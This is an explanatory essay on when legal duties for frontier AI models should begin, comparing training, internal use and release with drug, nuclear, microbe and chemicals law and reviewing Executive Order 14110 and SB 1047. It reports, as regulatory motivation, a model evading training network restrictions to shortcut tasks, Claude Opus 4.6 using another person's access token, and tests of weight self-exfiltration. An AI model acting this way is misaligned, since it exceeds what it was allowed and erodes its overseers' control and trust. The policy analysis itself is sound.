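# When Legal Duties for Frontier AI Should Begin: At Training, at Internal Use or at Release

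## When in a model's life can a legal duty begin?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The European Union started to regulate these companies through its AI Act of 2024, and California and New York did so through statutes of 2025. The laws require developers to provide such things as written safety plans, assessments of severe risks and reports of serious incidents. Legislators must also decide when these duties begin. For ordinary products, legal duties mostly begin at sale or first use. The choice is harder for AI because a model can do a lot of work, and some damage, before anyone outside the company has access to it.

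### The stages of a model's life

At the planning stage, the developer of a frontier model decides how large the model will be, how much data it will learn from and how much computing power the training will take, and reserves the chips. Engineers count computing power in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and several US laws set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take almost 3,200 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips running without a pause would take just under twelve days. The developer can estimate the computing power fairly well from the planned size and the amount of data, but it can only guess from earlier models how the new one will behave, since there is nothing yet to test.

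In pre-training, the next stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, which are the first thing anyone can examine. Findings from a snapshot are provisional but can be informative. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's testing and risks, Anthropic reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company therefore added a new safety check before employees got the model.

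Post-training turns the raw predictor into something people can use. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that reward success, so that it follows instructions, operates software tools and refuses some requests. The developer may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes. A law based only on the model as it stands at the end of pre-training would miss much of what the finished model can do. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

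A developer can also learn a lot by watching the model during this training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used software to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model had occasionally got round the network restrictions of its training environment and fetched data from the internet that let it cut its task short. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A developer can therefore have evidence of unwelcome behaviour before any employee has given the model real work, and may be the only one to have it at that point.

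Internal testing overlaps with post-training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model, using automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and attacks on the model by outside experts. Government bodies were among the outside testers of Mythos Preview. At this stage the developer has direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, though some of it depends on judgment. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they were no longer very informative, so the company relied on trends and its staff's impressions.

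Next, employees may use the model to write code, draft legal documents or run experiments for the next model, often giving it more freedom than customers ever will. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists some of the differences: fewer safeguards, access to the company's private code and sometimes the ability to start training runs. The model's mistakes now affect real systems. In February 2026, Anthropic described a case in which an employee asked Claude Opus 4.6 to submit a code change for which it had no login. The model searched for an access token, found one that it recognized as someone else's, and used it.

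Real work also brings out behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic's new check on Mythos Preview was a 24-hour review in which only a small testing group had access to the model. Staff ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel, including replaying a week of real internal coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The review found no coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic concedes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Rare failures show up only in large numbers of transcripts, and a small group working for a day cannot reproduce the long and varied tasks of a whole workforce. This is one company's account of one model, but the admission is against the company's interest and the same explanation would apply to other models.

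Developers usually give selected outsiders access next. Anthropic gave a few customers early versions of Opus 4.6 to try, and it offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. General release opens a model to everyone, though the public version may differ from the one selected partners get. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. From this stage on, the developer is no longer the only source of information about the model. Users report problems, researchers test the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals.

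Changes also continue after release. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page include a change to Fable 5's biology safeguards, the model's return after an interruption in access, and two successors, 5.1 and 5.2, the first within three months. A law that attaches duties to "a model" has to specify which of these changes creates a new model.

### What counts as internal use, and what counts as release

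Internal use, which many sources call internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, without giving outsiders access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that develops it. Meta's similar definition, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), covers models available exclusively to Meta's personnel. Kwon and Casper also require that the system already be performing tasks and generating value, which separates internal use from development, where a tool exists but nobody yet relies on it.

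The difference between these wordings matters when a legal duty depends on the term. If access is enough, internal use starts when the first employee outside the training team can log in. If the model has to be doing useful work, internal use starts later, and only the company can say when. Internal use also doesn't have to end in release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before making it public, and that a company may keep a model internal permanently.

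Release means giving customers or the public access to a model, through a service or by publishing its weights, but the term is not always used consistently. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes in one place that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners and in another that the model has not been released. Under the definition above, this was a limited release, because the partners were outsiders who used the model for their own work. Outside evaluators who only test a model for its developer are a different case, and it is debatable whether a statute that refers to access for "a third party" includes them.

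Unlike a release, internal use often has no definite start date, because the company uses snapshots of the model while training continues. Anthropic writes that it deployed several snapshots of Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". One could defend dating the start to the first snapshot that any employee tried, the first that engineers used for ordinary programming, or the week in which most of the staff had the model. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal systems there may be "no single triggering moment". They also note that the California and New York statutes refer to a developer using a model "extensively" inside the company but do not define the word.

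The difficulty is real, but the companies are partly responsible for it. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a snapshot as soon as in-training evaluations suggested that it was ready. With Mythos Preview, internal use had to wait for the 24-hour review, which gave that use a start date. But that date applies only to the first early version, and the company went on to change the model. Its monitoring found most of the rule-breaking in the earlier versions, which staff used first, and less in the final one.

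### Who, when and what

Discussions of AI law often conflate thresholds, triggers and duties. A threshold is the size or capability that a model or company must reach to fall under the law, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A trigger is the event that makes a duty fall due, such as the start of training or the first sale. The duty is what the developer must then do, which may be to notify an authority, write a safety plan, secure the weights against theft, test the model, or refrain from something, such as release.

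A law can use training compute to decide which models it covers without imposing any duty during training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the 10^26 threshold to identify advanced systems. It would forbid developers to deploy such a system without complying with a federal evaluation programme. But as Kwon and Casper show, the bill defines "deploy" as releasing the system or providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not apply to a company that trained a model with twice the threshold compute and kept it for its own researchers. The bill would also require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. That duty would arguably apply to the same company, but only if officials knew the model existed.

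When a duty can begin depends on what it requires. Before a training run starts, a developer can notify an authority of what it plans to do and write a safety plan based on what it expects. Security has to be in place by the time the weights are worth stealing, which happens during training. Testing requires at least a saved version of the partly trained model, and a rule against using or releasing a model that fails a test can apply only after the test. A statute that starts all its duties at one point will therefore impose some of them too early or too late, but a legislature can give each duty its own trigger.

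### The problem at either end

If a legal duty begins only at release, a developer could use an unreleased model for years, including to build the next one, without the duty ever applying. Stix and colleagues expected in April 2025 that this would become common, because automating AI research promises a lead over competitors, and a company with that lead has reasons not to share its best system. Events since then only partly support this prediction. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public but gave partners access, and two months later it released a somewhat more capable model to everyone with safeguards added. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether any developer keeps a stronger model purely for itself. Even when a model does reach the public, a duty that begins at release doesn't cover the earlier period when employees were using it, often with fewer safeguards.

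Starting the duty when training begins closes that gap, because the duty then covers the model whatever its developer later does with it. But it also applies before anyone can test the model, so the law has to rely on size, cost or the developer's own forecast. Such a duty may burden a model that turns out to be harmless, and it cannot require test results that do not yet exist. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar dilemma for AI policy as a whole. IISD's summary of it, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, explains that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A duty that begins at internal use would apply once there is a model to test and before any release, but it needs a starting date that many developers do not currently record.

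## Why do product laws start at sale, and which laws start earlier?

Under most product laws, duties begin when a product first reaches people outside the company that made it. The EU applies this market-entry trigger through separate acts on toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices, drones and many other goods. These acts share a small set of terms, which the European Commission explains in its *Blue Guide* (2022). The guide is not legally binding, but manufacturers and national authorities use it to work out when each act applies.

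### How the ordinary model works

A company makes a product available on the market when it supplies the product for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Placing on the market is the first time this happens to a particular item. This requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a product that already exists. The transfer can be a sale, loan, hire, lease or gift, and the goods don't have to change hands physically.

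The Commission calls this moment "the most decisive point in time" for applying the rules. By then the manufacturer must have designed the product to meet the essential safety requirements, assessed its risks, checked that it conforms, signed a declaration that it does, compiled a technical file and attached the CE mark. The manufacturer can check simple products itself, but an outside body may have to examine the design or the quality system for riskier or more complex ones. Much of this work, such as designing for safety, has to happen during development, but a manufacturer that abandons a prototype is never required to do it.

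A product that a company makes for its own use does not count as placed on the market, unless the particular act provides otherwise. Neither does stock in the manufacturer's warehouse, a pre-production unit transferred for testing, or a prototype shown at a trade fair under controlled conditions.

Some acts also apply when a product is put into service, meaning that its end user first uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. Where an employer supplies equipment to its own employees, their first use counts. The acts on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives also cover products that a company builds for itself. EU product law therefore covers some internal use, although a legislature has to write that into each act. For lifts, the Commission counts from the moment first use becomes possible, whether or not anyone has ridden in the lift. A law on internal use of AI could likewise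 count from the day employees get access to the model, which would be easier to establish than the day they start to rely on it.

### Reasons for waiting until supply

The Commission's legal reason for the EU's approach is that these acts exist to create a single market in goods. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the EU's Court of Justice held that goods lawfully sold in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A state could keep a product out only for failing essential requirements. From 1985 the EU therefore set common essential requirements, so that a product meeting them could be sold throughout the EU. A machine that never leaves the factory where it was built does not obstruct trade. This reason has little to do with where danger arises, so a legislature that aims to prevent disasters need not adopt it.

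The other reasons are practical. Most people a faulty heater can injure are exposed to it because somebody supplied it. Factory workers may be at risk earlier, but workplace safety law already protects them, so product law does not need to cover them.

Waiting until sale also lets inspectors examine a finished product. By then the manufacturer has stated its purpose, and authorities can check the product against that purpose and the ways people can be expected to use it. If they tested an early prototype, they might learn little about the version customers eventually get.

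Supply is also easy to see, unlike a prototype in a workshop. A seller has to advertise, take orders and deliver, and imported goods pass through customs, where officials can stop them. Under the Commission's guidance, authorities can treat an online offer as aimed at the EU if the site delivers there, accepts payment from EU customers and uses EU languages.

### Which assumptions hold for frontier models?

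Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws inherited three assumptions from product regulation: that development and deployment are separate in time, that risks come mainly from external use, and that duties begin at market entry. The first two are factual claims, and the third is a choice about legal design that makes sense if those claims are true and regulators can see when a product enters the market.

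Development is separate from deployment only early in a frontier model's life. At the start of pre-training there is nothing to use, but later the two overlap. The previous section described the use of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 before release. Pistillo cites developers' own documents indicating that Anthropic also used versions of Opus 4.7 substantially before releasing it, and that OpenAI used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. Kwon and Casper add that a model used to speed up work on its successor is doing both operational work and research. In that case, asking whether the company is "still developing" the model doesn't settle much.

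Product law partly addresses products that keep changing. Under the *Blue Guide*, a modified product counts as new if it meets three conditions. The change must alter its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, the hazard must be different or the risk higher, and someone must make the product available or, where the act covers it, put it into service. The law firm Cooley's commentary, *The New Blue EU Updates Key Blue Guide to Products Laws* (2022), identifies this test as an update in the 2022 edition. A software update can meet the test. It would work reasonably well for a released model that gains a dangerous new ability, but a model that stays inside the company would not meet the last condition unless the law also covers internal use.

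The assumption about external use is right for only some risks. A criminal can't get help with a cyberattack from a model that only employees can use, without stealing it or recruiting an insider, so release greatly increases that kind of risk. But a model with access to company systems can damage them before any customer sees it, as when Opus 4.6 found and used somebody else's access token. That incident was minor, and the worry about internal use is based more on what stronger models could do than on serious harm already on record.

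Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use affects later releases, because companies use today's models to build tomorrow's. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". This alone doesn't show that duties should begin before release, because a duty at release would still apply to the next Claude. The case for earlier duties is strongest if the older model can introduce flaws that a check at release would miss, or if the company's progress becomes so fast that regulators no longer have time to respond.

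Two practical reasons for starting legal duties at market entry are that a release is easy to observe and that the product is by then finished and can be tested. The first reason still applies to frontier AI, because a regulator can easily tell when a duty has begun. The second applies less well. A heater has a short list of intended uses, while a general-purpose model may be used both to write software and to answer medical questions, and its behaviour depends on the tools people connect to it. Testing at release is better informed than testing halfway through training, but it is less complete than product law assumes.

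### Drug trials: the duty begins with the first human subject

A US company also needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new drug, but another duty starts well before sale. A company or researcher may not begin a clinical investigation until an application to the FDA is in effect, according to *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A clinical investigation includes any experiment that gives the drug to even one person. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold or gives permission sooner, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011).

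The trigger is therefore the first human dose. A drug intended solely for laboratory tests or research animals is exempt, provided the sender follows the shipping rules. A company can make and discard hundreds of molecules without filing this application. The trigger reflects the purpose of the FDA's review, which under the rules is primarily to protect the safety and rights of the people taking part in every phase of a trial.

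By this point the FDA has evidence to review, because the application must include the animal and laboratory results that led the company to conclude that a human trial would be reasonably safe. The duties then grow with the number of people exposed. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 from several hundred to several thousand. Early trial plans can be brief on everything except safety, but later ones must be detailed. Before making a change to a trial that significantly affects safety, the company must submit the change to the FDA and get approval from an ethics board, though it can act at once to remove an immediate hazard.

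Kwon and Casper cite drug trials as a field in which regulators have information about a project before the product reaches the market. They are right, but the example gives limited support to a duty that starts at training. Training a model is more like making the molecule, and testing the model in a sealed environment is more like the animal studies. The nearest equivalent of the first human dose is the first time the model acts on real systems or deals with people outside the test team. The comparison therefore favours a duty that starts at internal use, with requirements that increase as access widens.

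The people at risk also differ. A clinical trial has named participants who have usually consented, and doctors can watch them for side effects. A model used internally might harm customers whose data it handles or strangers whose computers it reaches, and they may not know the model exists.

### Nuclear plants: permission before the foundations

US nuclear law starts earlier, before construction. Under the eCFR's *License required; limited work authorization*, nobody may begin to construct a reactor on the site where it will operate without a construction permit or one of a few equivalent authorisations from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A licence is also required to possess or use the plant, so the law covers an owner who never sells it. The eCFR's *Limited work authorizations* indicates that the newer framework for commercial plants also requires a construction permit or combined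 licence.

"Construction" here includes driving piles, laying foundations and assembling equipment in place, but only for parts of the plant that matter to safety or security. Before it has the permit, a company can explore, clear and excavate the site, put up fences and offices, and buy or build components elsewhere. The NRC explains in *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) that it wants to control only work with "a reasonable nexus to radiological health and safety" or to national defence and security.

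The regulator took decades to settle on this line. Its 1960 definition covered pouring the foundation and installing any permanent part of the plant. In 1968 it expressly excluded pile driving. In 1972, after Congress passed a new environmental law, it extended the permit requirement to clearing land. The 2007 rule no longer required a permit for site preparation, on the ground that the environmental law had not widened the agency's licensing powers, but it again required one for pile driving. The industry had complained that the existing process would needlessly add 18 months to construction schedules. Public Citizen and another campaign group opposed letting any work start before the full licence, warning that early work would make the licensing process look like a sham.

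The line may move again, since in July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed allowing certain early site work under a general licence once it has accepted an application for review. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a different rule was the first major reactor change to become final under the same executive order. Legislators who want AI duties to start "when training begins" should expect similar disputes over whether small trial runs, data collection or chip purchases count as a beginning.

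Legal duties for nuclear plants probably start early because the foundations and safety systems help determine how safe the plant will be later, and many mistakes would be hard to correct once it is built. Danger during development doesn't explain these early duties, since pouring concrete exposes nobody to radiation.

Training a frontier model, like building a reactor, is expensive and fixes some properties of the result. But a reactor applicant can submit a safety analysis based on well-understood physics and engineering, while a frontier AI developer has no equivalent method for predicting a model's behavior from its training plan. The developer can also retrain, restrict or delete the model far more easily than a utility can dismantle a reactor.

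One part of the nuclear rule would transfer well to AI. A company can ask for a limited authorisation to start on the foundations before the NRC has decided on the full permit. The company must have a plan to restore the site if the project fails. It does the early work at its own risk, and the NRC will not consider the money already spent when it decides on the full permit. AI developers will also have spent a great deal by the time a model is ready to test, and will have a strong interest in using it whatever the tests show. A law could state from the outset that the cost of training will not count in favour of permission to use or release the model.

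### Modified microbes: one law for the laboratory, another for release

The EU regulates genetically modified micro-organisms from the moment someone makes them. Directive 2009/41/EC covers "contained use", which includes modifying, growing, storing and destroying such organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The user must assess the risk beforehand and notify the national authority before first using premises for this work. The directive sorts the work into four classes. After the first notification, further work in the lowest class can go ahead without another, while work in the two highest classes needs the authority's written consent. The rules start this early because a microbe that escapes from a laboratory can reproduce and spread across borders, even if nobody meant to release it.

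Deliberate release comes under a separate law, Directive 2001/18/EC, which applies to modified plants and animals as well. An organisation needs consent for a field trial, even if it does not plan to sell anything, and needs further consent to place the organism on the market. Under the directive's step-by-step principle, organisations should relax containment and increase the scale of release only if earlier steps show that it is safe to continue.

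Of the four fields, this one is the closest to frontier AI in one respect. Model weights, like microbes, can need secure containment even if nobody plans to release them, and a thief can easily copy them. The risk classes are harder to adapt to AI, because a biologist can often start from what is known about the parent organism and the inserted gene, whereas an AI developer has little more than earlier models to go by. Leaked weights also do not spread by themselves, as microbes can. Somebody has to run them on suitable hardware, unless the model becomes able to arrange that itself.

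### Chemicals: how much research is still research?

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (Regulation 1907/2006), falls outside the scope of the *Blue Guide*, and its central duty can apply before a substance is sold. A company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency if it manufactures or imports one tonne or more a year, although lighter rules apply to substances that are used up on site in making other substances. The law aims to protect human health and the environment, and people can be exposed to a chemical while a factory is producing it.

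REACH has separate rules for two kinds of research. "Scientific research and development" means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Quantities that small don't need registration anyway, but this research is also exempt from the authorisation requirement and from restrictions on particular hazardous substances. "Product and process orientated research and development" covers work such as pilot plant trials, where a company develops a manufacturing process or tests uses for a substance. Even if it uses more than a tonne, the company gets a five-year exemption from registration, which the agency can extend, but it must notify the agency of the substance, the quantity and any customers taking part. The agency can require, for instance, that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, in reasonably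 controlled conditions, and that it never reaches the public.

A company can't avoid REACH simply by describing large-scale production as research, because the quantity, the controls and the commercial purpose all matter. The EU AI Act also exempts some research, but with no comparable limit on scale. An AI rule modelled on REACH could leave small academic experiments alone and require a short notice from a company that trains a very large model for eventual commercial use. The weak point would be the measure of scale. Tonnage doesn't measure how harmful a substance is, and REACH accepts that imprecision partly because larger volumes tend to mean more exposure. Training compute gives some indication of what a model can do, but not of how many people or systems it will affect.

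### How far the comparisons reach

These four fields were chosen because they have early triggers, so they are not evidence that the law generally intervenes early when an activity is risky. EU product law leaves most prototypes to workplace safety rules, even though a prototype machine can crush the engineer who tests it. Danger during development seems to lead to a separate early duty mainly when other laws do not deal with it adequately, or when it can extend beyond the people doing the work. Another reason, seen in the nuclear rule, is that some decisions are hard to reverse.

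The danger of a training run changes as it goes on. In early pre-training, the model predicts text and has no means of acting. In later training, it may have software tools and some connection to a network, and Mythos Preview got round its network restrictions at that stage. The contained-use rules for microbes are a reasonable guide for this later period, because the developer is working with something that can get past a barrier, but they are a poor guide for the first weeks of pre-training, when the main concern is whether the developer will be ready for what comes next.

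An AI regulator would also have less evidence than regulators in the other fields. The FDA gets animal data, the NRC gets an engineering analysis, and a biosafety authority gets a description of a known organism. Before a training run, an AI regulator would get plans and forecasts, which are a weak basis for deciding whether the finished model will be safe. A licence to train therefore could not serve the same purpose as a construction permit for a reactor.

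## What did Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 require before and during training?

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, led to a requirement that companies report large training runs to the federal government. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to prepare safeguards before training a frontier model and to assess the model before using it. Neither measure required a licence to train a model, and neither is in force. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Their wording still matters because the drafters had to define when training starts and what counts as using a model.

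### Executive Order 14110: reports on planned and current training

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

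These companies had to report on their current and planned training, and on how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they guarded them, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The duty to report was ongoing, so it could cover a model's whole development. Companies had to report the same things whether they kept a model to themselves or sold access to it.

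Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own technical thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run slower, but anyone who owned one could probably train a reportable model within weeks. The cluster report therefore gave the government a sign of who was able to train such a model, even before anyone had planned a run.

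The order required reports on planned training, but its interim threshold awkwardly referred to a model that "was trained" with a given amount of compute. The sensible reading is that planned compute counted too, since otherwise the words about planned training would have had no effect.

### Why the order could require notice but not permission

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute. The act lets the president obtain information from any person to enforce or administer it, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department reasoned that defence suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable and secure they were, and what an enemy could do with them.

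Ashley Mehra (2025), in the Mercatus Center policy brief *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that this stretched the act too far. The act's traditional purpose is to secure supplies of physical goods, while the order was partly a response to concerns such as discrimination and job losses. But Mehra accepts that the act's power to gather information was a plausible basis for the reporting duty. The objection seems weak against a single industry survey, which the act expressly allows, and stronger against permanent reporting on AI safety. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but still urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

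The choice of statute also limited what the government could do with an early warning, because a power to collect information doesn't include a power to forbid a training run. If officials had learned of an alarming plan, they would have needed another law or the company's cooperation to stop it.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made reporting under the order quarterly. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within the next six months. Notices would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October.

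The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the subjects in the order, along with anything else relevant to the model's safety and reliability or to national security. The bureau wanted to know how companies protected the training process and the weights. It also wanted test results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software to influence events, and on whether the model could copy itself.

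The proposal did not require a company to get approval before training, and it set no test that a model had to pass and no waiting period like the 30 days before a US clinical trial. A company could email its notice on 15 April, start training on 16 April and answer the bureau's questions during the run. Besides looking for dangers, the bureau wanted to learn whether the government should do more to stimulate the development of these models.

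The proposal's definition of training covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning after pre-training, so a company could not avoid the rule by giving the later stages another name. But the proposal did not explain whether pre-training and post-training were one run or two. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for post-training would exceed the threshold only if the two were counted together. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities it did not cover.

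The rule would have covered internal use only indirectly. A company's use of the model for its own work after training was not in itself a reportable activity. The bureau could have asked about such use after a notice, because the list of topics was open-ended, but it did not have to. CCIA also found it unclear what duties a company had for a model it had already reported and was still running.

### How often, and how far ahead?

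The trade groups objected mainly to the quarterly schedule. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, and CCIA both wanted reports every six or twelve months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for annual ones. The bureau had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, the most it expected. SIIA and CCIA called this much too low. They may be right, since companies know better than the bureau how long such answers take. But even five times the estimate would be less than one full-time employee's work, a small cost for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

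The reporting schedule also determines whether a notice arrives before or after training. Neither SIIA nor CCIA proposed a longer planning horizon with less frequent reports. If companies reported once a year and looked only six months ahead, a run due to start in the eighth month would not appear in a notice until it had started, and perhaps finished. Reporting every six months would avoid that problem for runs planned well in advance.

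Quarterly reports would have missed some runs too. A company that filed its notice on 15 April, decided on 20 April to train a large model, and finished the run in June would not have had to report it until 15 July. Its answers to the bureau's questions might not have arrived until late August. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, pointed out this gap. It wanted companies to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week, partly so that they would have no incentive to start risky runs just after filing. It also suggested tying the reporting interval to the typical length of large runs. Prompt notice of unplanned runs looks like an improvement that would take companies little work, because a company that has just committed a large cluster to a new model almost certainly knows about it.

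MIRI also wanted the bureau to ask how companies used their models to speed up their own AI research, which would have brought the internal use of most concern into the reports. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips. These would have given officials a way to learn of training runs that companies failed to report. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) objected to using compute thresholds at all.

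Commenters on both sides worried about confidentiality. An early notice gives the government details of models that competitors and foreign spies don't yet know about. SIIA and CCIA considered email too insecure for these notices, and MIRI wanted the strongest protection for the most sensitive technical details. A law that starts at training has to keep this information secure. The problem is less serious for a law that starts at release, when the model's existence is already public.

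### What companies actually reported

The government did collect some information before it proposed the rule. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans to survey companies training large models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, the bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". This statement apparently referred to the survey, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

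The bureau later wrote that it had collected information through the survey, so at least some companies must have answered. The Defense Production Act prohibits publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so outsiders don't know which companies replied or whether any described a future run. Judging by SIIA's comments, the questions covered benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, companies' safety frameworks, pauses in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA disliked the focus on pauses and thought it more useful to ask whether the right safeguards were in place.

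Developers may have had few large runs to report. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The quarterly reports never started. The order therefore provides little evidence on whether advance notice helps a government.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The bureau does not appear to have finalized its proposed rule or formally withdrawn it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. While the act remains in force, a president could probably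 order another survey without asking Congress.

Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework that applies at a later stage. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

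### SB 1047: one duty before training, others before use or release

SB 1047 would have required developers to do more than provide information. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Three events would have triggered duties: the start of a model's initial training, its first use for anything beyond training or evaluation, and its release by the developer for commercial or public use.

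Before initial training, section 22603(a) required the developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer itself controlled. Finally, it had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test the model for the risk of "critical harm" and under what conditions it would shut the model down.

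Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A case like Claude Opus 4.6 using someone else's access token would almost certainly have been far too minor to qualify.

The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and send a copy to California's attorney general. The state would therefore have learned that a company was about to train a very large model, at least the first time that company did so. But the developer did not need the attorney general's approval and could start training as soon as its preparations were complete. Some items on the pre-training list, such as an annual review of the protocol, could only happen later, so those duties ran from the start of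 training.

SB 1047 would also have required data centre operators to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The attorney general could have requested the operators' records. This would have given the state a source of information other than the developer, except when a company trained on its own hardware.

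The next duties applied before use or release, whichever came first. Under section 22603(b), the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. Section 22603(c) prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Within 30 days of the first use or release, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance that included the result of its assessment.

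SB 1047 did not directly prohibit training a dangerous model. A developer could train one, keep it secure and study it, as long as nobody used it for anything else. The developer did have a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks, and a court might have held that starting an obviously reckless training run breached that duty. During and after training, the developer also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, such as a theft of the weights that increased the risk of critical harm.

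The bill thus gave different duties different triggers, and left the judgment about the model's risk until there was something to test.

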